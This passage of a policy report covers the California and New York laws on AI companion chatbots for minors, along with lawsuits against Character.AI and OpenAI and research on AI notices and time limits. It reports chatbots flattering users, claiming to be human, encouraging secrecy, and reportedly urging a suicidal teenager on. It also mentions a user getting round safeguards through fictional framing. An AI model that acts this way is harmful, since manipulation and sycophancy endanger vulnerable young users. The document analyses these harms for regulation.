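SB 1119 lists fourteen kinds of output. Several are familiar from other laws, such as encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating. Eight concern the relationship itself or the child's use of the product:

- claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
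- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship
- encouraging the child to get around parental controls or hide their use

SB 1119 comes closest to defining sycophancy in its clause on flattery, but that clause doesn't cover a chatbot that pleases a child by agreeing with her. For example, a 14-year-old might write that all her friends secretly hate her, and the chatbot might tell her she is right. AB 1064 would have covered this reply because it restricted validation at the expense of accuracy or safety. SB 1119 has no such restriction, although the operator may still have to address such replies if its risk assessment shows that they could cause severe emotional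 harm.

Operators may not sell children's personal information from the chatbot or use it to target advertising. They can still show a child labeled ads based on interests the child expresses in the current session, such as a shoe ad for a teenager who writes about running.

### When a child is in danger

An operator must give a child who mentions suicide a clear and timely referral to a crisis service. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat, it must also notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, offer a direct connection to the 988 hotline or a similar service, or do both. The operator must tell the child when it is notifying a parent, and may not notify a parent if this would put the child at risk of serious harm.

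Under the law, an operator can respond to a credible threat of imminent self-harm by connecting the child to a hotline without notifying a parent, although Senator Padilla's office described parental notice as required. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It must then keep the relevant records for at least three years, which would help a family that later sues.

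Compared with China's mandatory notice to a contact, California's rule makes more allowance for a teenager who fears a parent's reaction, such as a gay 16-year-old with hostile parents. But it also makes a parent who could have helped more likely to learn of the danger too late.

### Assessments, audits and penalties

Before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, it must assess the risk of four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious invasions of privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must explain how it tested for these harms and justify any decision to use only public benchmarks. It must then take reasonable measures against any risk it finds.

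Independent auditors will check compliance every two years, starting by January 1, 2029 for chatbots already on the market. The public will see only a high-level summary. The attorney general will receive a longer summary and may ask for the full report "for cause," but must keep it confidential.

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032. OpenAI and Google will need one before then, but most dedicated companion apps probably won't, so a startup with a few million users could operate for five years without one.

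Under SB 1119, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue, but only over the crisis protocol, default settings, notices, other in-product safeguards and harmful outputs. Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress," and financial harm must exceed $1,000. SB 1119 sets no minimum award, unlike SB 243, which guarantees a successful plaintiff at least $1,000 per violation.

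### New York's twelve unsafe features

Article 48 is much shorter than California's law and requires no risk assessment, audit, time limit or parental control. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) instead lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features." The table paraphrases them and gives invented examples.

| Unsafe feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is a human, real or fictional, is alive or feels human emotions | "I was nervous for you all morning" |
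| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure | "As your best friend, I'd skip the party" |
| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals, even on request | "Personally, I like your second essay better" |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "You're the most talented person I talk to" |
| Raising the user's emotions unprompted | A homework session opens with "Are you feeling lonely today?" |
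| Using health information or personal matters learned over twelve hours ago or in an earlier session | "Did you make up with your dad after Monday's fight?" |
| Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | "They make me say I'm an AI" |
| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors | The attorney general can add these by regulation |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Praise for skipping meals |
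| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | "Let's keep this between us" |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | A violent story continues past a safety limit because the user is absorbed in it |
| Sexually explicit material | A written sexual role-play |

The list covers much more than companions that pose as friends. Because it mentions fictional people, a history app could not let a 13-year-old interview a simulated Abraham Lincoln unless an exemption applied. The ban on opinions applies even if the user asks for one. If a student asked which of two essays was better, the chatbot could compare their strengths but could not state its own preference.

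New York's law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. Gioino (2026), in *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action*, describes the clause as covering people-pleasing replies built to keep kids engaged, but the statute isn't limited to those. California allows praise that fits the context, but in New York the attorney general or a court will have to decide whether "well done" after a difficult proof is flattery or feedback. Still, the word "sycophancy" gives New York a better basis than California for acting against a chatbot that agrees with everything a child believes.

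New York's memory rule is also stricter. It bans chatbots from using personal matters from any previous session, even one that ended ten minutes ago, so the twelve-hour limit matters only in very long sessions. Parents can't lift the ban. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about minors' health, but the law's text prohibits only using the information, not storing it.

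New York's rule, unlike California's, has no safety exception. If a boy writes on Tuesday that he wants to die and sends a vague message on Wednesday about being tired, the rule appears to prevent the chatbot from taking Tuesday's message into account. The operator could argue that its crisis protocol under Article 47 requires the chatbot to consider that message, since Article 48 leaves Article 47 in place. The attorney general should settle this question early, because a cautious operator might otherwise erase warning signs like Tuesday's message.

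It is also unclear whether a single prohibited reply would violate the law. The law has no "reasonable measures" standard, and a feature counts as unsafe if it generates a prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction. But the law bans providing "design features," so an operator could argue that one stray compliment from a model trained to avoid them is an error, not a feature. If courts reject this argument, the law will require the same impossible guarantee that AB 1064 would have.

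### An age check inside the ban

Under Article 48, an operator may provide an unsafe feature only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to determine this. A covered minor is a user who the operator actually knows is under 18. Because Article 48 also requires the check, an operator doesn't benefit from never asking users' ages, as it would under other laws with the same knowledge standard.

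A 40-year-old who has passed an age check can therefore have a companion that claims to love him. If he refuses the check, he gets the same restricted chatbot as a child. A 15-year-old who gets past a sound age check can lawfully use the full version until the operator learns that the user is a minor.

Companies must verify users' ages before offering any of the twelve features. An operator that removed the features for everyone would apparently not need to check anyone. Several news reports, including Yanes (2026), *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, describe the age verification requirement without this condition.

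Until the attorney general's rules are ready, operators can check age by any reasonable method that guards against evasion and keeps little data. They can accept a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. They must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't use government ID or that keeps the user anonymous. They must generally delete the information right after the check.

### Exemptions, penalties and the start date

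The law covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses." Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that no ruling has yet settled whether this includes general-purpose chatbots. The wording almost certainly covers them, since chatbots like ChatGPT respond in this way.

Chatbots offered solely for customer service, efficiency, research or technical assistance are exempt only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose." Systems that businesses use internally are exempt without that condition. OpenAI could argue under Article 47 that ChatGPT is primarily a work tool, but this argument fails under Article 48 because ChatGPT will also discuss personal topics such as a breakup. Even a store's assistant loses the exemption if customers can get it to discuss other topics.

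The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, restitution and any profits from the violation. A court can also order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which could cost a large developer far more than the fine. Families can't sue under the law.

Article 48 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to its text and to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The date caused some confusion because the governor's office said only that the rules would apply "in the coming months," as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*. Bot Mutiny also saw a news report that gave June 1. It notes that Hochul approved the bill with a memo, which might record a change. New York governors sometimes use such memos to note amendments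 agreed with legislators, but legislators must still vote on those amendments. Unless they change the date, operators will have had about nine weeks from the signing to prepare.

### A bad day under both laws

A 15-year-old girl might write "I had a bad day" to a companion that knows her age. It might reply, "That sounds hard. Is it still about last week's exam? I've been worried about you. You're brilliant, and one grade can't change that. I'm always here for you." Yanes cites a study by the research organization RAND in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

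| Part of the reply | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| "That sounds hard" | Allowed | Allowed, as a direct response to what she wrote |
| "Is it still about last week's exam?" | Allowed only if a parent has turned memory on | Prohibited if the exam is a personal matter, as it probably is |
| "I've been worried about you" | The operator must take reasonable measures against it | Prohibited |
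| "You're brilliant, and one grade can't change that" | Depends on whether the praise is out of proportion | Probably prohibited as flattery |
| "I'm always here for you" | Probably encourages reliance for emotional support | Probably implies a personal relationship |

In California, the sentence about the exam is the easiest to prove unlawful. If no parent has turned memory on, the operator has broken a rule it could have followed with a simple setting. For the sentence about worrying, the operator could defend itself by showing that it had trained and tested the model to avoid such claims. The girl could sue only if the violation caused her serious emotional distress, which one kind message almost certainly would not.

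In New York, the attorney general could act without proof of harm. The statute doesn't specify whether the reply would count as one violation or four, so the maximum penalty could be $25,000 or $100,000.

A reply such as "That sounds hard. What happened?" would probably satisfy both laws. If the girl brings up the exam herself, the chatbot can discuss it for the rest of the session. But she has to explain her week again, and she loses the sense that someone remembered. Legislators in both states consider that sense part of the danger, because it gives a teenager more reason to confide in software than in a friend. The colder reply may still be worse for a girl who has nobody else to tell.

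### Whether the rules cover too much

The Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The council's memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, gives the example of a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer." The council warns that losing educational chatbots would hurt students from lower-income families most, because these students use the chatbots in place of private tutors.

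The memo addresses an earlier version of the bill, and legislators later removed two of the provisions it criticized, a ban on words such as "I" and "me" and a right for injured users to sue for punitive damages. The memo's claim that "How can I help you today?" would count as an emotional question is weak. But its tutoring example still applies, since the sentence contains both an opinion and praise, and the law has no exemption for education. A narrow algebra tutor might qualify as technical assistance, but one that helps with every school subject probably wouldn't.

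The law doesn't ban tutoring as such, because an AI tutor can comply by saying "That's correct" and explaining why. The main risk is that companies will decide that strict rules and large penalties make teenagers too expensive to serve. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." The attorney general can write regulations and could reduce this uncertainty by defining flattery and personal opinions.

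The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) and four other groups made similar complaints about California's SB 1119. Their letter on the March version objected to two phrases that remain in the law. They asked how a chatbot could offer general wellness tips without appearing to "diagnose or treat" a child, and they doubted that anyone could predict what would cause severe emotional harm to a "reasonable child," a term that covers both a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old.

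Legislators accepted several of the coalition's other requests. They tied the privacy and discrimination harms to existing law, set fixed maximum penalties, and removed the explicit references to punitive damages. They also dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general share audit reports with qualified researchers. Dropping it protects trade secrets but keeps outside experts from learning which safeguards work. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the American Innovators Network warned that startups would face disproportionate costs. The revenue threshold for audits partly addresses that concern.

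Some critics would leave more of these decisions to families. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that a feature that is addictive for one child may be valuable for another. It recommends tools that let parents set time limits or restrict sycophantic language. California follows this approach for time, notifications and memory, though the protective settings are on by default. New York doesn't follow it. Parental controls work best for children with attentive parents, and those children may not be the ones most at risk.

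### What age checks cost

The Business Council also objects that age checks force operators to collect sensitive data about every user, including adults. A data leak is much more damaging if the check links a user's identity to intimate conversations. The council says that checking every user contradicts the law's actual-knowledge standard, but the two are compatible because the standard protects an operator that checked properly and was deceived.

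New York's deletion rule and its ban on other uses of the data reduce the risk only if companies comply. Companies must also offer an alternative to government ID, but this may not help much because a face scan would qualify. California's signal reveals less, since the app needs to learn only the user's age bracket. However, it may misidentify a child using a parent's old phone as an adult.

Adults in both states who don't want to prove their age can keep their privacy by accepting a restricted chatbot, where the operator offers one. In New York, this means a companion without opinions, feelings or memory of anything personal. That is a small loss for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it removes most of the product for someone who relies on a companion.

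### The sponsors' case

The sponsors mostly answer these objections by pointing to the harm. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored New York's law with Assemblymember Alex Bores, said AI companies had "profited from rolling out chatbots to underage consumers," LaCasse reports. Hochul said no company should be "peddling chatbots to kids" that encourage self-harm or pretend to be their friend. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which supported the bill, contrasted it with bills the industry had "killed or gutted" in other states. It also noted that Attorney General Letitia James, who will enforce the law's vague terms, helped develop the bill.

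These statements are a good argument for regulating companions that pose as friends, but not for preventing a homework assistant from giving an opinion or remembering that a student is dyslexic. In California, Wicks said the authors had negotiated with stakeholders for months and "held the line on the essential safeguards." The final text supports this, since it kept the limits on emotional claims, flattery and memory, and the concessions were on audits and penalties. California's approach is easier for an honest operator to follow, but its "reasonable measures" standard will make it harder to prove that a careless one broke the law.

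## Lawsuits, enforcement and the dispute over federal law in the United States

In the United States, the main lawsuits over companion AI rest on laws that do not mention chatbots. Bereaved parents have sued under product liability and negligence law, and states have sued under general bans on deceiving consumers. These cases challenge design choices that the companion statutes do not regulate, including some that affect adults. They have also raised the question of whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. If courts decide that it does, they could strike down parts of the new state laws.

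### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's model and rehired the founders. *Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarizes her allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage of the case.

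Sewell talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. One of them told him to stay faithful to it and not to encourage other women's interest. He withdrew from his family, quit the basketball team and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the character. In their last exchange, he asked what would happen if he came home to it right away, and it urged him to. Neither message mentioned suicide, so a simple keyword filter would probably have missed the danger.

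Many of the alleged defects concern how the company made its software resemble a person. The characters stuttered, used fillers such as "Uhm," and displayed three dots as if typing. Many insisted that they were real people, and one presented itself as a licensed therapist. The app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also criticized the chatbots' memory, which she said "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids."

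The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was not a product. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the central claims to proceed. She held that the app is a product when a claim concerns its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

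The claims against Google over its alleged role in developing the technology also survived. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that the court's reasoning could expose any company that supplies a language model for someone else's product. By contrast, most US companion laws impose duties only on the operator.

Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the design caused Sewell's death. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

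### What happened to Character.AI

After the lawsuits, Character.AI added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from back-and-forth conversations with characters and let them create only one-off stories or videos. This went much further than California's SB 243, signed the same month, which lets a user the operator knows is a minor chat for hours as long as the operator sends reminders. The lawsuits were probably an important reason for the change, but the company was also under pressure from regulators and senators.

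Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 13, 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company also blamed high development costs in its filing. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company and leaves injured people competing with other creditors for its remaining assets.

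The sale also made users' intimate conversations a business asset. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data. The standard contract the company filed on November 5 included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). A court could still impose such conditions when it approves the sale.

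On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports 21 million user accounts. Adults' characters and chat histories will move to the new owner, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

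### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on August 26, 2025. Their 16-year-old son Adam had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. California named SB 1119 after him. The Raines' suit applied the argument made against a companion app to ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot.

The Raines allege that before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide. They say OpenAI also instructed the model to assume that users had good intentions, making it less likely to treat a message as a warning sign. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged Adam's messages, but the company did nothing. The parents also object to ChatGPT's humanlike language and simulated empathy. They say it told Adam that his family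 didn't understand him the way it did, and discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, that he got around safeguards by pretending to be writing about a character, and that he broke the terms of use. It also says that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted.

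A chatbot that made a hundred referrals might satisfy a law that requires only a referral, even if it gave harmful replies in between. But a jury in a negligence case can consider the whole history and ask whether the company should have ended the conversation or alerted someone. Oregon's law addresses the same weakness by requiring a further intervention when a user ignores a referral.

The case is pending, so the allegations remain unproven. OpenAI has since added parental controls, and in August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter safeguards for younger users.

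### Regulators use consumer protection law

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. The FTC asked how they test for harm to children, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies had to answer but did not have to change their products. The agency doesn't appear to have published findings by early December 2026.

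In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies about chatbots' sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). In a second letter in December, more than 40 attorneys general described humanlike design and the manipulation of users to keep them engaged as "dark patterns," a term usually used for website designs that trick people, for example by hiding the cancel button. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes the letter's examples, which include chatbots that claim, in conversations with children, to be human and to feel abandoned.

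Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. Its claims are for product liability, negligence and deceptive practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. Arizona further alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

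The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some of those orders would also restrict the development of self-improving AI, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That demand has little to do with companionship and may be hard to justify under a consumer protection law.

OpenAI points to its existing safeguards and says teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. It also says nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures don't refute the allegations. The average could be this low even if a small group talked to the chatbot for hours, and a teenager who uses it for homework may also confide in it, as Adam Raine did.

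In August 2026, Meta settled similar suits with nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Eight attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, are suing OpenAI, compared with 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from Platformer. The AI suits are still at an early stage.

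### Why the companion statutes remain untested

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have paid a penalty under a companion chatbot statute, and none of the prominent cases described here relies on such a statute. Some of the dozens of private suits against OpenAI may include a claim under SB 243, which allows injured people to sue.

Timing explains much of this. Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine died before any of the companion laws took effect, and only New York's, California's and Hawaii's first rules are in force. Of the eight states suing OpenAI, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have companion laws that take effect in July 2027, and the other five have none. All eight can act now under consumer protection law, on behalf of adults as well as children.

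### What product liability can reach

Legislators have to decide in advance which products and behaviors to regulate, whereas a court hearing a product liability claim decides after an injury whether the design was unreasonably dangerous. In many states, the injured person has to show that the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. The claim doesn't depend on whether the product counts as a "companion," whether it asks unprompted questions about feelings or whether the company knew the user's age.

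Suppose a 35-year-old woman with bipolar disorder talks to a chatbot every night. It praises her increasingly grandiose plans, remembers them and messages her when she is away. She stops sleeping and ends up in the hospital. New York's Article 47 entitles her to regular notices that she is talking to software, but California's SB 243 may not require them. If she never mentions suicide, neither law requires the operator to respond to her condition. But she could argue in a product liability suit that the company should have limited the chatbot's flattery, paused the conversation or turned off its memory when signs of mania appeared.

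Such claims can sometimes cover people who never used the chatbot, while the companion statutes are mostly about the user's own safety. In August 2025 a 56-year-old man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself, after ChatGPT had apparently agreed with his paranoid suspicions about her.

Judge Conway's distinction between design and ideas still limits these claims. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* emphasizes that the app counts as a product only for defects in its design. A missing age check or a timer that sends messages at night is clearly a matter of design. A plea such as "don't leave me" is harder to classify because it is expression, but the company may have trained the model in a way that makes such replies common. A plaintiff would do better to challenge the training and the missing safeguards than the plea itself.

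Courts have drawn a similar distinction for social media. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users publish. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026) quotes a California judge who found that the law did not bar every claim about addictive features, because companies could fix some defects without altering what users publish. A chatbot company has a weaker case for this protection, since its own model writes the replies.

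Lawsuits are nevertheless a poor replacement for rules. They come after the harm, and a plaintiff must prove that the chatbot caused it, rather than an existing illness or a family crisis. Someone who has only become lonelier will usually have no claim. A settlement compensates a few families but sets no rules for other companies.

### Whether chatbot output is speech

Character Technologies argued that its characters' replies deserve the same protection as books and songs. It cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, Courthouse News reports. The company also argued in its motion that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, according to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

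A court must first decide whether the output is speech. A song has an author who meant something by it, whereas no person chose the words that a chatbot sent to Sewell. But people wrote the training text, a company shaped the model, and the user reads the reply as language. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage," leaving open whether later evidence or argument would change her mind.

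Supporters of broad speech rights criticized the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech organization FIRE, calls the analysis cursory and notes that the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the judge was wrong to doubt that answers and comments in words are speech. The criticism has some force, because a rule that no AI text is speech would let a government ban chatbot output that criticizes it.

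The second step rests on people's right to receive speech. Conway held that Character Technologies could assert this right on its users' behalf, according to MTSU, a Tennessee university that publishes on First Amendment law. A company could therefore challenge a statute even if its software has no rights of its own.

### Notices compared with bans

If the output is protected speech, the analysis turns to the kind of rule the state has made. A required notice adds information without changing the rest of the conversation. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, a state can generally require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information that prevents consumers from being deceived. "You are talking to an AI" fits that description well. A required warning that companions damage friendships would be easier to challenge, because the evidence for it is open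 to dispute.

A ban on certain chatbot replies removes something that the user might want to read. If the ban depends on what a reply says, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. States have more freedom to restrict commercial speech and can ban misleading advertising altogether, but most companion replies don't advertise anything. The table applies these principles to four kinds of rule, assuming that courts treat chatbot output as speech.

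| Rule | What it affects | Likely strength in court |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Adds a factual statement | Strong |
| Ban on claiming to be human | "I'm a real woman, typing this myself" | Fairly strong when the claim deceives the user, weaker for role-play that the user requested |
| Default that turns off memory or notifications | How the software works | Fairly strong, though a company could say that it limits what users receive |
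| Ban on opinions or flattery | "I like your second essay better" | Weak, because the rule depends on content |

New York's Article 48 is the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, since it bans chatbots from giving personal opinions even when a student asks for one. The state can argue that the law protects only minors and regulates a deceptive product feature. Protecting children is a compelling interest, but minors also have speech rights, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling them violent video games. New York would have to show that a chatbot's opinion of a student's essay harms children and that no narrower rule, such as a ban on opinions that encourage isolation or secrecy, would work.

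California's requirement of "reasonable measures" is milder, but it also restricts replies based on their content. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found the notices and advertising limits in the April version of SB 1119 likely to be constitutional. Its First Amendment analysis did not discuss the restrictions on flattery or claims of consciousness, which are much harder to defend.

Vague wording is a separate risk. Courts have blocked parts of California's law on age-appropriate design, and the committee traced the law's vagueness problems to subjective standards about possible detriment to children. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, did reject a broad claim in 2026 that the law was an unconstitutional content-based restriction. A company could make the same vagueness objection to New York's undefined terms "flattery" and "sycophancy." Even if the attorney general defined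 them, a ban that restricts too much speech would still be unconstitutional.

### Congress and the president

Congress could settle these disputes with a single national rule, but it was "doing little to regulate AI" in late October 2026, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify every user's age. The AI LEAD Act, introduced a month earlier, would let people bring federal product liability claims over AI systems. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, after which supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

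The GUARD Act is stricter than SB 1119 because it would bar minors from even carefully designed companions. It would give families in every state the same protection, but a lonely teenager could turn to a general-purpose chatbot that its definition doesn't cover. The AI LEAD Act would do more for adults, since liability would depend on the harm, not the user's age.

In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asks his advisers to propose a federal law that would override state rules. The order says the proposal should not override state laws on child safety, but it doesn't expressly apply that exception to the task force. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and California and New York enacted their new rules after he signed it.

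Earlier attempts at preemption failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't reasonably follow dozens of different rules. Opponents say that overriding the states before Congress passes its own protections would leave users less protected than they are now.

An exception for child safety in a federal preemption law would probably preserve SB 1119 and Article 48, but it might not preserve New York's notices to adults or Washington's rule against chatbots claiming to be human, as it applies to users over 18. The law would also have to specify whether people can still sue under state product liability and consumer protection law. If it blocked those suits, adults would lose their main current legal protection against chatbots' flattery, memory and unprompted messages.

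## Evidence on whether the required measures work

A state defending a ban on flattery in court will need evidence that the ban protects children, and legislators need similar evidence to choose between notices, time limits and design rules. Most research so far documents harm. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This finding is a good reason to act, but it doesn't show whether a hotline number, session limit or age check would have changed those conversations.

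No published study appears to have compared users' wellbeing before and after a companion law took effect, or checked products against each clause of California's SB 243 or China's Interim Measures. The best evidence comes from experiments on features similar to those the laws require, and from audits in which researchers pose as users and record the replies.

### AI notices and reminders

An AI notice can only inform people who don't already know that they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested an AI label on 1,500 UK adults in late July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure duty took effect. Each participant chatted briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the label and also read the chatbot's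 instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

The AI label made no practical difference. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without it and by 13.1 points with it. People felt about as warmly toward the chatbot and found it about as manipulative whether or not they saw the label. In every group, 98% to 99% said afterward that they had talked to an AI, so almost nobody needed the label to know this. Disclosing the chatbot's intent and instructions cut the change in opinion to 6.3 points.

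This was a single political conversation, so it can't show how a notice affects an attachment that has grown over months. But research on emotional use is consistent with the result. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' posts, found that people attached emotional significance to chatbots they knew were artificial. A notice about intent might help them more, such as one telling users that the company earns more when they talk for longer. Nobody seems to have tried this with companions, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such notices.

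Some researchers think reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and that confiding deepens attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen the bond that legislators want to weaken. It could also make isolated people feel more alone by reminding them that their one source of support isn't a person. They warn that in the most extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

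The argument about confiding has some support from *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a longitudinal study which found that disclosing personal matters to a companion can increase dependence. But no trial has shown that reminders increase attachment, and the warning about suicide relies heavily on one young person's final message. Laestadius's most practical suggestion is to study when a service should pause its reminders. New York's three-hour schedule makes no exception for a user in distress.

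Frequent warnings may also become redundant. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested real-time risk warnings on people who already used ChatGPT or Claude, and recommends limiting repetition. All participants started without warnings, so the study can't fully separate the warnings' effect from other changes over time. Its advice still fits poorly with the hourly notices that Washington will require for minors. A single notice at the start is easier to justify, since it adds little burden and may help the one or two people in a hundred who don't realize they are talking to software.

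### Breaks and time limits

No experiment appears to have randomly assigned companion users to breaks or session limits. The evidence for them is mostly studies that link heavy use to harm. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a several-week trial in which some heavy or emotionally expressive users showed more loneliness and reliance, while other users got short-term relief. Lonely people may talk for longer, so this pattern doesn't prove that shorter sessions would help them.

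Attachment can also grow in sessions far shorter than the legal limits, such as California's one-hour default for children. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 UK adults were asked to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points out of 100 per week, although most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access.

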